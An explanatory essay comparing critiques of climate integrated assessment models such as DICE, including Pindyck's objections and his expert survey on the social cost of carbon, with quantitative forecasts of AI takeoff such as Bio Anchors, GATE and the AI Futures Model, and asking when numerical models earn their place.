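# What critiques of climate integrated assessment models teach about quantitative forecasts of AI takeoff

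## How climate-economy models and AI takeoff models are built

An integrated assessment model (IAM) links a physical or technical process to the economy in one chain of equations. Economists built the first ones for climate change in the early 1990s. These models are best known for estimating the social cost of carbon, which is the total damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

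Since 2020, people who forecast AI progress have built similar models. The inputs are computing power and research effort instead of emissions, and the outputs are estimates of when AI will be able to write all of a company's software, when it will do all of the company's research, and how quickly it will improve after that. Forecasters use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research or cognitive work to far exceeding human ability, though each model sets its own start and end points.

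Climate-economy models have had critics for as long as governments have used them. One of the bluntest, the MIT economist Pindyck (2013), wrote in *Climate Change Policy* that the models tell us "very little" about policy. Pindyck argued that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, that the equations for economic damage have no basis in theory or data, that the models tell us nothing about catastrophe, and that their results look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Any of these criticisms might also apply to models of AI takeoff, depending on how similar the two kinds of model are, part by part.

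### From a tonne of carbon to a dollar figure

DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), developed by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, is the easiest climate IAM to follow. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) identifies it as one of three models that dominate calculations of the social cost of carbon, along with PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) and FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation, and Distribution). The paper also warns that DICE has no definitive statement and that its documentation contains small inconsistencies between text and equations. Many later papers reproduce the 2016 version. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus have since published a 2023 version with a new carbon cycle and larger damages, but its components are linked in the same order.

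Nordhaus's model is built on a standard growth model named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. In each period, people split what the economy produces between consumption and saving. Savings become capital, which raises later output. Nordhaus added a third use for output, cutting emissions. *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (2019) describes carbon in the atmosphere as a negative "natural capital stock", something like a debt. Reducing it leaves less to consume now and more later. The modeller fixes the paths of labour and technology in advance.

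The model runs in five-year steps. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) lists six quantities that the equations carry from one step to the next: the capital stock; the amounts of carbon in the atmosphere, upper ocean and deep ocean; and the temperatures of the air and sea. The only choices at each step are how much to consume and what share of emissions to prevent.

Emissions from industry are proportional to output:

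E = σ × (1 − μ) × Y

Here Y is output, σ is the carbon released per dollar of output, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents. The carbon spreads through the three reservoirs, and the part that stays in the air traps heat.

The amount of warming that follows depends mostly on climate sensitivity, the temperature rise that would result, after something like 50 years, from doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is hard to estimate because warming causes further changes, such as more water vapour and less ice, that cause more warming. If the warming without any feedback is W and each degree causes another k degrees, the total is W + kW + k²W and so on, which equals W / (1 − k). Raising k from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) surveyed 22 studies in 2007 and put the expected value of climate sensitivity at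 2.5 to 3°C. Pindyck averaged the distributions in those studies and found roughly a 5 percent chance that the true figure is above 7°C.

Next comes the damage function, the equation that turns a temperature rise into lost output. In DICE-2016 it takes up hardly any room. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) gives the form, and *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) gives the coefficient:

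Q = (1 − Λ) × Y / (1 + 0.00236 × T²)

T is the warming in degrees, Λ is the share of output spent on abatement, and Q is the output left to consume or invest. Damage is about 2 percent of output at 3°C and about 8 percent at 6°C. Critics dispute both the coefficient and the assumption that damage rises with the square of warming.

The cost of abatement is proportional to μ, the fraction of emissions prevented, raised to the power 2.6. Later cuts therefore cost more than early ones, and preventing half of all emissions costs about a sixth as much as preventing all of them. The price of a "backstop" technology, one that could replace fossil fuels entirely, sets the cost of preventing the final tonne. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that these equations make mitigation a cost to the economy by construction, so they cannot represent a cut that saves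 money.

Damage mostly comes late and abatement costs come early, so the modeller needs an exchange rate between years. Nordhaus adds up the utility of consumption over all future periods and gives later periods less weight. In the simplest case the discount rate on future consumption is

R = δ + η × g

where δ stands for pure impatience, g for the growth of consumption per head, and η for how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Nordhaus's 2008 settings, a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, give 5.5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now then counts for less than five dollars today. At 3 percent, the rate on which a US government working group settled, it counts for about 52.

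A solver searches for the path of consumption and abatement that yields the most discounted welfare. The social cost of carbon is the total discounted loss from one more tonne of emissions in a given year. It can be estimated by adding the tonne and running the model again, but the solver gives it directly as the ratio of two shadow prices, the welfare lost through one more tonne of emissions and the welfare gained from one more dollar of capital. The working group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND over a range of inputs and produced a central estimate of $21 a ton in 2010, which it raised to $33 in 2013.

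A second family of IAMs, the process-based models such as GCAM, MESSAGE and REMIND, describes power plants, fuels, transport and land use in detail and by region. Modellers mostly use them to find the cheapest energy pathway that stays within a given temperature limit, and the pathways in IPCC reports come from such models. Many of them contain no damage function and produce no social cost of carbon, so much of Pindyck's critique does not apply to them. The two families can be combined, as in *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment*, which uses output from models run on a standard set of socioeconomic scenarios to set the exogenous inputs to DICE. Takeoff models resemble DICE much more than they resemble GCAM, because they have few equations, they lump whole industries together, and readers consult them for one number.

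### Compute, automation and research

Forecasters of AI have no carbon cycle to borrow from physics. They rely on a regularity in the data instead: AI systems have become more capable, and fairly predictably so, as developers spent more computation on training and found algorithms that got more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two in one number:

E = C × S

C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, with algorithms ten times as efficient as in the base year, counts as 10²⁷. How fast S grows is uncertain. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites studies in which the raw compute needed for a fixed score halves every 9 to 16 months, which means S grows by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 a year. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation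 in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, assumes that S grows fivefold a year. It lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties in any such forecast.

METR's other key uncertainty is how effective compute translates into automation of real work. Imagine all the tasks that people do, lined up from easy to hard. Below some level of effective compute, E₀, AI can do none of them; above a higher level, E₁, it can do them all. In between, the simplest assumption is that the automated share f rises in a straight line with the logarithm:

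f = (log E − log E₀) / (log E₁ − log E₀)

If E₁ is 10,000 times E₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds another quarter of the tasks. METR uses an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

The tasks that remain after automation limit how much faster the whole job goes. If machines finish a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people spread themselves over the rest, the work goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99 percent makes the work 100 times as fast. Forecasters call this factor uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI help. Overall AI progress speeds up by a different factor, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips, which faster coding does not supply.

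The third piece comes from growth economics. In a semi-endogenous growth model, progress comes out of research, but every advance makes the next one harder to find, so growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. For software the equation is

growth rate of S = R / Sᵝ

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Hold R constant and growth slows as S rises. Add the equation up over time and S turns out, once the starting point has stopped mattering, to be proportional to total past effort raised to the power 1/β. One doubling of cumulative effort therefore doubles software efficiency 1/β times. That number is r, the returns to research effort.

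Whether r is above or below 1 matters a lot because AI may come to supply the research effort. If R grows in proportion to S, as it would if better software meant proportionally more automated research on the same chips, the growth rate of S is proportional to S¹⁻ᵝ. When β is below 1, and r therefore above 1, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress fades unless something else, such as new chips, sustains it.

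### From Bio Anchors to GATE

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used effective compute but left out the feedback in which AI speeds up AI research. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as a reference point. Because the brain is only a rough guide, the estimate was a wide probability distribution, with some weight on the possibility that no amount would be enough. Two trends were set outside the model. Better algorithms lowered the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increased the size of the largest training run. Transformative AI would arrive when the largest training run met the requirement, and the median date was 2050.

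Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modelled that feedback loop in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, in which a single parameter governs how easily one input can replace another. Their output determines the capital, compute and level of automation in the next time step, so AI that can do a fifth of the research helps produce AI that can do more of it.

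Davidson timed takeoff from the point where AI could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could perform 100 percent. Davidson's best guess was that AI at the 100 percent level needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI at the 20 percent level. To get a distribution of outcomes, Davidson used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from assumed distributions. In the median run, AI could do all cognitive work in 2045, after a takeoff of 3.6 years (among runs in which such AI arrives before 2100). AI's own contribution to research shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

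GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) incorporates Davidson's gap between the start and end of automation into a fuller model of the economy. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

The development module converts spending on chips, chip research and software research into effective compute. A leading AI chip costs about $30,000, so a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year. Hardware and software efficiency improve by semi-endogenous equations like the one above, except that investment replaces research effort and both efficiencies have a ceiling. Unlike better algorithms, better chip designs don't improve the chips already in use. The module slows growth by making rapid expansion disproportionately expensive and by retiring about 30 percent of the compute stock each year as it wears out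 or becomes obsolete. Waste heat limits total compute, and Epoch AI derives this limit from 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives in a year.

In the automation module, the straight-line rule gives the share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI sets the starting share so that the model reproduces the fraction of world output now spent on compute. The model separately calculates how much work gets done on each task in "digital workers", meaning the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person at it. Within limits, developers can also replace about a tenfold increase in training compute by running a model for longer, using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run it.

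The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with capital and a fixed factor such as land. Tasks are complements, so a vast supply of labour for the automated tasks raises output little while the other tasks lag behind. As automation proceeds, output grows, and some of the extra output is invested in chips and research. This investment increases effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated and raises output again.

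In GATE, a benevolent social planner decides how much to reinvest. The planner divides output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training new models and running existing ones, so as to maximise the discounted consumption of a representative household. The welfare function is the one Pindyck writes down for climate IAMs, apart from notation and a term for population growth. It therefore brings a rate of time preference into AI forecasting. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure.

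A planner suits DICE because DICE is a tool for finding the best policy. But if someone reads GATE as a forecast, its investment path shows what would be best for the household, given the equations and, in the basic version, perfect foresight. AI companies may not spend that much. Epoch AI partly addresses this with two optional additions, a "myopic" planner who undervalues research and a planner who does not know in advance how much compute full automation will take. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, technical progress outside AI, and any new kinds of work that appear over time.

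### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model is narrower than GATE but more detailed. It represents a leading AI company, with its chips, researchers and software, and has no household or world economy. It takes the growth of the company's computing power and staff as inputs, using a series of assumed values, and calculates how far AI automates and accelerates the company's research.

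Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated the effective compute needed to reach an AC from METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it can complete at a stated success rate. The modellers guessed what time horizon an AC would need and extrapolated the trend to find the corresponding effective compute. Before that point, partly automated coding speeds up research a little, so the milestone arrives sooner.

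The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can do all AI research so well that human researchers are no longer needed. Faster coding brings diminishing returns in this stage because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Progress depends on "research taste", which means choosing good directions, picking the experiments worth running, and learning from the results. The model calculates research effort as taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. In the original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. The model also assumes that the taste of AI systems improves as effective compute grows.

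The third stage, from SAR to superintelligence, uses the same equations as the earlier stages, but the outcome now depends on the balance between two of them. Better software improves the AI's taste, which in turn produces better software, while ideas keep getting harder to find. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder, progress accelerates even without new chips or faster coding. This happened in 38 percent of simulations run with the original settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. In many of the others, the company still reached superintelligence through growing compute, but more slowly.

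METR counts 33 parameters in the larger model. A METR note by Thomas Kwa presents a simpler version with eight. It keeps the semi-endogenous equation for software and the link from effective compute to automation, but drops time horizon and research taste. Without research taste, it can estimate when AI research becomes automated but cannot describe the takeoff afterwards. Its median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, and Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". This gives some reassurance about structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which equations are right rather than which numbers to put into them. The reassurance is limited because Kwa started from the larger model and kept most of its structure.

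The modellers have revised the AI Futures Model repeatedly in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the structure but assumed faster growth in time horizons, which moved the median dates about a year and a half earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the structure too in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and added coding uplift and company revenue as two further ways of locating the milestone.

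A simple version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that this speedup factor minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to a factor of 20. The factor minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The full model adds changes in the growth of compute and staff, and the effect of automation on research itself.

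The AI Futures Project also began to simulate the training run of the leading model, because software improvements have no effect on capability until a company trains a system with them. This change made the very fastest takeoffs less likely. The project's website now shows an index of benchmark performance by default instead of effective compute. The modellers explained that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model's equations still use effective compute, so this doubt applies to the quantity on which the whole line of compute-based models depends.

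Each modeller publishes two forecasts: the model's output under their own settings, and an all-things-considered forecast in which they adjust for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, but Lifland's all-things-considered forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. The newest forecasts are much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that they all now expect SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

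### Matching the parts

Set beside DICE, the takeoff models have a recognisable counterpart for most of the links, and three of the pairings matter most.

Climate sensitivity corresponds to the strength of the research feedback in AI takeoff models. Both reflect how strongly a process feeds on itself, and a modest change in either feedback can greatly change the outcome. In the formula W / (1 − k), where W is the warming without feedbacks and k is the feedback strength, warming settles at some level as long as k stays below 1, but software progress with r (the returns to research) above 1 does not settle until it nears some physical limit. Climate sensitivity is also a property of the planet, whereas the returns to research depend on how companies organise their work and may shift as machines take over that work from people.

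The damage function in a climate-economy model corresponds to the link from compute to automation in an AI takeoff model. Both convert a quantity that scientists or engineers can measure into one that economists care about. This is also the step where the modeller has to extrapolate furthest beyond the data, to temperatures at which no modern economy has operated or to AI systems that nobody has built.

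The loosest match is between the headline figures, which are the social cost of carbon in climate-economy models and an arrival date in AI takeoff models. The social cost of carbon is a price that regulators use to value a one-tonne cut in emissions, and it depends on a judgment about how much the future matters. An arrival date doesn't require that judgment, but it also doesn't put a value on anything, and it means little until someone defines what is supposed to arrive. GATE could produce something closer to a price because it has a welfare function, but the AI Futures Model could not.

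The feedback loops in the two kinds of model also affect errors in opposite ways. In DICE, warming lowers output, which lowers emissions, so the economic loop slightly dampens a mistake in the damage function. In a takeoff model, automation produces more of whatever drives automation, so a mistake in the automation link can grow on every pass, which makes the AI modeller's job harder in this respect.

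| Link in the chain | Climate IAM (DICE) | AI takeoff model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | Emissions, in proportion to output | Chips and research effort | Close in GATE, where output pays for both; the AI Futures Model takes growth in chips and staff as given |
| What builds up | Carbon in the air and oceans | Effective compute | Scientists measure carbon directly; effective compute is an estimate |
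| Strength of the feedback | Climate sensitivity | Research feedback: r, or the race between taste and harder ideas | Similar role, but research feedback can run away |
| From the technical to the economic | Damage function | Link from compute to automation | Close; both reach far beyond the data |
| Cost of holding back | Abatement cost | None | The AI Futures Project forecasts progress as fast as is technically feasible |
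| Weighing present against future | Discounted welfare | GATE's planner; none in the AI Futures Model | Nearly identical in GATE |
| Headline result | Social cost of carbon | Arrival date of AC, SAR or full automation | Loose: a price against a date |

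## Deciding whether to build a numerical model at all

Someone who wants to know what a tonne of carbon costs, or when AI will take over AI research, can build a model like the ones above or ask informed people for their judgment. Climate economists have argued over this choice since 2013, when Pindyck called IAMs "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Pindyck suspects that the economic effect of large warming may be unknowable, in which case better research could not fix the models. He also thinks the models do harm because people mistake a computed number for knowledge.

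*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) illustrates the harm a numerical model can do with the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s. Their builders took a short verbal argument, that resources are finite and so the economy must soon shrink, and attached growth rates to it. The argument ignored the way rising prices reduce demand and encourage substitutes, but people trusted it partly because it came out of a computer. Pindyck does not put IAMs on the same level, and values the early ones as teaching devices that helped economists see how emissions, temperature and output fit together. He objects to using them to produce numbers. The discount rate largely determines the result anyway, and changing it matters far more than swapping one model for another. Nordhaus, with a high rate, estimated a social cost of carbon of $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern, with a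 low one, estimated more than $200.

### Plausible catastrophes and rough probabilities

Pindyck compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, and does not conclude that governments should wait. He proposes dropping the chain from emissions to temperature to damage and asking directly about the outcomes that would justify drastic action. Analysts did something similar in the Cold War. They had no data or model for estimating the probability of a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they considered plausible events, and the results still helped in judging arms control agreements.

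The analyst starts with a short list of catastrophic falls in world output, whatever might cause them, and gives each a probability that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept. In Pindyck's illustration there is a 20 percent chance that GDP is 10 percent lower fifty years from now, a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent lower, and a 5 percent chance that it is 50 percent lower. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP. The analyst then works out B, the present value of avoiding these losses, and ΔE, the total cut in emissions that would avoid them, and divides:

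social cost of carbon = B / ΔE

If B stays large for all reasonable discount rates and probabilities, the case for strict limits holds. Pindyck admits that this is also a model. Its advantage is having so few parts that nobody could mistake it for a description of how the climate affects the economy.

Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, tried the method on a large scale. In spring 2016, Pindyck emailed a ten-minute questionnaire to 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change in the previous ten years. It asked how fast emissions would grow without new policies, how much GDP climate change would most likely cost by 2066 and by 2150, and how probable it was that the loss in 2066 would reach 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent. It also asked what growth rate of emissions would all but rule out a loss of 20 percent or more, and what discount rate to use.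 About 1,000 people replied. Pindyck discarded incomplete, incoherent and outlying answers, which left 534.

To get from these answers to a price, Pindyck fitted a probability curve to the reported chances of each loss and then cut off the part of the curve at 20 percent and above. The benefit of removing that tail is

B = β × Y × (L₀ − L₁) / [(R − g) × (R + β − g) × (1 − e^(−50β))]

where Y is world GDP, L₀ and L₁ are the expected losses in fifty years with and without the tail, R is the discount rate, g is economic growth, and β sets how quickly damage builds up. The cut in emissions is

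ΔE = (m₀ − m₁) × E / [(R − m₀) × (R − m₁)]

where E is current emissions, m₀ is their growth rate without new policies, and m₁ is the growth rate that avoids the catastrophe.

An imaginary expert who sees a 9 percent chance of losing a fifth of GDP or more has an expected loss of about 5.1 percent, or 2.3 percent without the tail. Suppose GDP is $75 trillion and grows at 2 percent, emissions are 33 billion tonnes, the discount rate is 4 percent, β is 0.01, and emissions growth has to go from plus 2 to minus 2 percent a year. The benefit B is then about $89 trillion and the emission cut ΔE about 1.1 trillion tonnes, which gives $81 a tonne. The discount rate matters less than it does in an IAM because the formula discounts the emission cuts as well as the benefits. Raising the rate from 2.5 to 6 percent lowers the result from $121 to $65.

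Pindyck calculated a figure for each respondent from the real answers, and the overall average was $291 a tonne. The averages were $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists, at a time when the US government was using about $40. Pindyck also pooled the answers, which gave the results below. The low and high figures in each row come from fitting different curves to the same answers, and "confident" means a self-rating of at least 3 out of 5.

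| Whose answers | Respondents | Social cost of carbon per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 534 | $209–295 |
| Confident respondents | 230 | $108–138 |
| Everyone, with more outliers removed | 409 | $147–243 |
| Confident respondents, with more outliers removed | 212 | $67–86 |

Pindyck declined to choose between about $80 and about $200 because the choice depends on whose expertise counts. He also acknowledged that people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, that some may have exaggerated, and that climate scientists may not know exactly what GDP includes. In a full expert elicitation, an interviewer would question each person and clear up such misunderstandings, which is impossible with an anonymous questionnaire.

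A further problem is that the pooled estimate for economists is $149 with one curve and $348 with another, although both curves fit the answers about equally well. The last step therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of equation, which is one of the things Pindyck dislikes about IAMs. Even so, every pooled estimate is well above $40, and that comparison deserves more trust than any individual figure unless the sample leans heavily towards people alarmed about climate change.

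### The case for writing the model down

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, start from what a regulator has to do. In 2006 the US agency that sets fuel economy standards left out estimates of carbon damage because it judged them too uncertain, which in effect gave carbon a value of zero. A federal appeals court sent the rule back in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency's next proposal used $7 a ton, the average of a global estimate of $14 and a domestic estimate of $0. A few months later it recommended $2 for domestic damage and $33 for global damage. The Environmental Protection Agency, drawing on the same survey of the literature, put global damage at $40 or $68 depending on the discount rate. Each agency still needed a number after declining to model, so it improvised one.

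Metcalf and Stock consider the alternatives to the government's use of IAMs: ignoring the cost of carbon, letting each agency set its own, borrowing the carbon prices of other jurisdictions, building a single official model, and appointing a panel of experts. They reject the panel because nobody can replicate its judgment, and because governments tend to balance such panels by viewpoint rather than scientific standing. Pindyck would let the experts draw on any model they like, so Metcalf and Stock are wrong to object that his proposal bans the use of IAMs and would therefore exclude many of the people who know most. Their point about replication is sound, although rerunning an IAM also reproduces the modeller's guesses.

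A written model can also be corrected in public. Between 2010 and 2016 the government's central value for a ton emitted in 2020 rose from $26 to $42, partly because modellers had updated the damage functions and added sea level rise. Metcalf and Stock want the social cost of carbon to be revised regularly in this way, with outside review. *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming* reviews a quarter-century of changes to DICE and finds that the major revisions came mostly from the economic side. It also notes that standard statistical tests do not apply to such models, so the corrections reflect what modellers have learned about the parts. Nobody has been able to check an old estimate of the social cost of carbon against the true value.

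Weyant (2014), in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, replies that calling IAMs useless "fundamentally misconceives the enterprise". People cannot solve interacting equations in their heads, and a model lets them see what follows from a given assumption. Weyant credits IAMs with practical lessons, such as the importance of broad international participation and the volatility in carbon prices that an emissions cap can produce, but considers the numbers a better starting point than final answer. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, adds that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the science rather than from how people build models. Experts who answer a questionnaire face the same gaps. The disagreement is over whether equations make these gaps easier or harder to see, which depends a good deal on the reader.

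One position in between is to use models for insights rather than numbers, as in *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*, a short note from C2ES, a US climate policy organisation. Howard and Sylvan (2016) also take a position in between. They propose keeping the IAM but calibrating it with many experts' answers, so that it depends less on its builder's opinions.

### The same dispute over AI

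The AI Futures Project's case for modelling resembles a defence that Pindyck set out to answer, that experts have models in their heads anyway and may as well write them down. The group says it forms its overall view by weighing many considerations, and that equations let others inspect this weighing. It acknowledges that data support only some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which readers can change on its website. When a critic challenged the model behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland argued that forecasting AI timelines is important and that a forecast covering all the significant factors needs some intuitive estimates. Publishing a model is therefore worthwhile, he argued, because it makes the reasoning clearer than a vague justification would.

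The modellers have at least changed their minds in response to their model. The December 2025 version pushed back their median date for full automation of coding by three to five years, which they attributed more to better modelling than to new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with intuition and mostly sided with the model. But their forecasts have since moved much earlier again, and revising a model does not guarantee a better forecast.

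The pseudonymous critic titotal, who criticized the *AI 2027* timelines model in detail, declined to offer a rival model and advised people to make plans that are robust to the uncertainty. This is reasonable, since a critic can show that a forecast lacks support without having a better one. But a planner still has to decide which dates to prepare for, and preparing for takeoff in both 2027 and 2050 costs more than preparing for one of them. A planner with a limited budget therefore still needs some rough weighting of the dates.

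A commenter on a rationalist forum went further, writing that an estimate like Bio Anchors may have some value as a private exercise but should not be published if it needs that many caveats. The commenter had faced a smaller version of this problem in 2015, when an employer wanted to know the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter explained this at the start of the report and gave readers a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond in each case.

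That was probably the right decision for carbon fibre, where the client could do without a number. In AI, the public will hear dates even if a modeller withholds an estimate, because people at the leading companies offer them freely, seldom with equations. Something similar happened with carbon before 2010, and it is a reason to publish an estimate, provided that the caveats are always presented with it.

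### How far the comparison carries

Lifland's critic compared the *AI 2027* model to a climate model with an arbitrary surge in damage. Lifland replied that climate change is fundamentally better suited to grounded quantitative modelling than artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added, while noting that he was not an expert, that even climate modellers seem to disagree on qualitative grounds about many settings. His concession seems to weaken the case for takeoff models, because if IAMs are close to useless with physics behind half of their equations, takeoff models ought to be worse.

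AI forecasters have less physics to rely on than climate modelers do. Even Pindyck accepts that scientists can argue coherently about climate sensitivity, whereas AI forecasters have no physical law for predicting how much ability a given amount of computation will produce. Pindyck is harshest about the damage function, which lacks that grounding in physics, and most of a takeoff model beyond the chips consists of similar equations.

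AI forecasts can be tested sooner than estimates of climate damage. The effects of today's emissions extend over 50 to 200 years, and nobody will ever observe the damage from a single tonne. A forecast that an Automated Coder will arrive in 2027 can be checked within a couple of years, and new AI systems provide evidence every few months, so forecasters can find out which of their methods work. But one arrival is a single trial, which cannot refute a wide probability distribution, and progress in coding is weak evidence about what happens after AI has taken over research. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less for the speed of takeoff than for arrival dates.

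Takeoff models other than GATE also don't need a discount rate, the input responsible for most of the gap between $11 and $200. Pindyck's argument that the model distracts from a choice about values therefore doesn't carry over to them. But a different assumption may largely determine their results. Lifland's critic argued that the date in *AI 2027* came almost entirely from assuming faster-than-exponential growth.

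But the lack of a price also weakens the best argument for having a number. A regulator who leaves out the cost of carbon is treating it as zero, whereas someone who plans for AI without naming a date is making a much less specific assumption. A funder who pays for safety research that will take ten years is betting that takeoff is at least ten years away, or that the work will be useful even if it isn't. To examine that bet, the funder needs the probability of takeoff within ten years rather than the median date.

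Disagreement over the end points causes trouble for both sides. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether researchers estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability. Pindyck's respondents were all estimating the same quantity, even if their idea of GDP may have been hazy. A survey about takeoff would first have to settle what counts as takeoff.

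Experts' intuitions are also less dependable here, because no one has had repeated feedback on predictions about superintelligence. Another of Lifland's critics made this point against the intuitive inputs to takeoff models, and it applies just as much to answers on a questionnaire. Takeoff models lack the physics that IAMs draw on, but Pindyck's alternative of surveying experts is also weaker for AI. So it is too quick to argue that because IAMs are close to useless, takeoff models are worse.

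### When a model earns its place

How accurate a model must be depends on its use. Exploring mechanisms requires the least accuracy, and Pindyck does not object to it. A takeoff model is worth building for this purpose if it shows something that is hard to see without equations and does not depend on one guessed number. For example, scarce chips limit the gains from automated coding, whatever year the Automated Coder arrives.

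Bounding requires the modeller to show more, namely that the answer stays on the same side of a threshold that matters to a decision for every set of inputs an informed critic would accept. Pindyck's survey roughly met this standard. It could not establish whether the social cost of carbon was closer to $80 or $200, but every pooled estimate was above the government's $40.

Takeoff models can sometimes do the same. In December 2025, a model run with Lifland's settings gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder, and Lifland's own judgment was 30 percent. A precaution worth taking at 10 percent is worth taking at either figure. For a gap of less than three years, the model gave 43 percent and Lifland gave 60 percent, so a decision that depended on whether this was more likely than not would change with the figure used. All four figures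 come from one forecaster, and a proper test would include inputs from sceptics. A short list of outcomes and probabilities might work as well as a model with 33 parameters. If reasonable inputs give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand, a flowchart is better than either.

Forecasting a specific date is much harder to justify. It requires a milestone that people will recognise when it arrives, measured inputs, a result that changes little under plausible alternative equations, and a record of roughly accurate forecasts by the same method. No takeoff model has all of these. Forecasts of automated coding a year or two ahead come closest, because they rely on short trends that modellers can check every few months. A date for superintelligence depends on the returns to research at levels of ability that nobody has observed, so a modeller who publishes one should present it as a personal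 judgment.

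## Choosing parameter values and showing which are guesses

A forecaster has to choose a value for every parameter in a model. Some values come from measurement, some from asking people, and some from the forecaster's own judgment, but a reader can't tell from the equations which are which. Pindyck thinks climate modellers have so much freedom in choosing these values that they can get almost any result they like.

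### How one rate moves the price of carbon

The discount rate, R = δ + η × g, is the standard example. Nordhaus's 5.5 percent rests on a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, chosen to match market data. Stern, whose 2007 review called for immediate and drastic cuts in emissions, argued on ethical grounds for a δ, or impatience, of about zero and set η at 1, which gives 2 percent for the same growth in consumption. The value today of $100 of damage in 100 years is then

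Stern: 100 / 1.02¹⁰⁰ = $13.80

Nordhaus: 100 / 1.055¹⁰⁰ = $0.47

Someone who accepts Stern's values should be willing to pay 29 times as much today to prevent the same damage as someone who accepts Nordhaus's. Stern put the cost of carbon at over $200 a ton, at least ten times Nordhaus's 2008 estimate of around $20 or less. The discount rate explains only part of that gap, because Stern's assumptions about warming, damage and abatement costs were also outside the usual range. Pindyck points out that either economist would have reached roughly the other's answer by using the other's inputs.

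In this example η matters more than δ, though ethical arguments about discounting tend to concentrate on δ. With Nordhaus's other values unchanged, setting δ to zero raises the present value from $0.47 to $1.98, while setting η to 1 raises it to $3.21.

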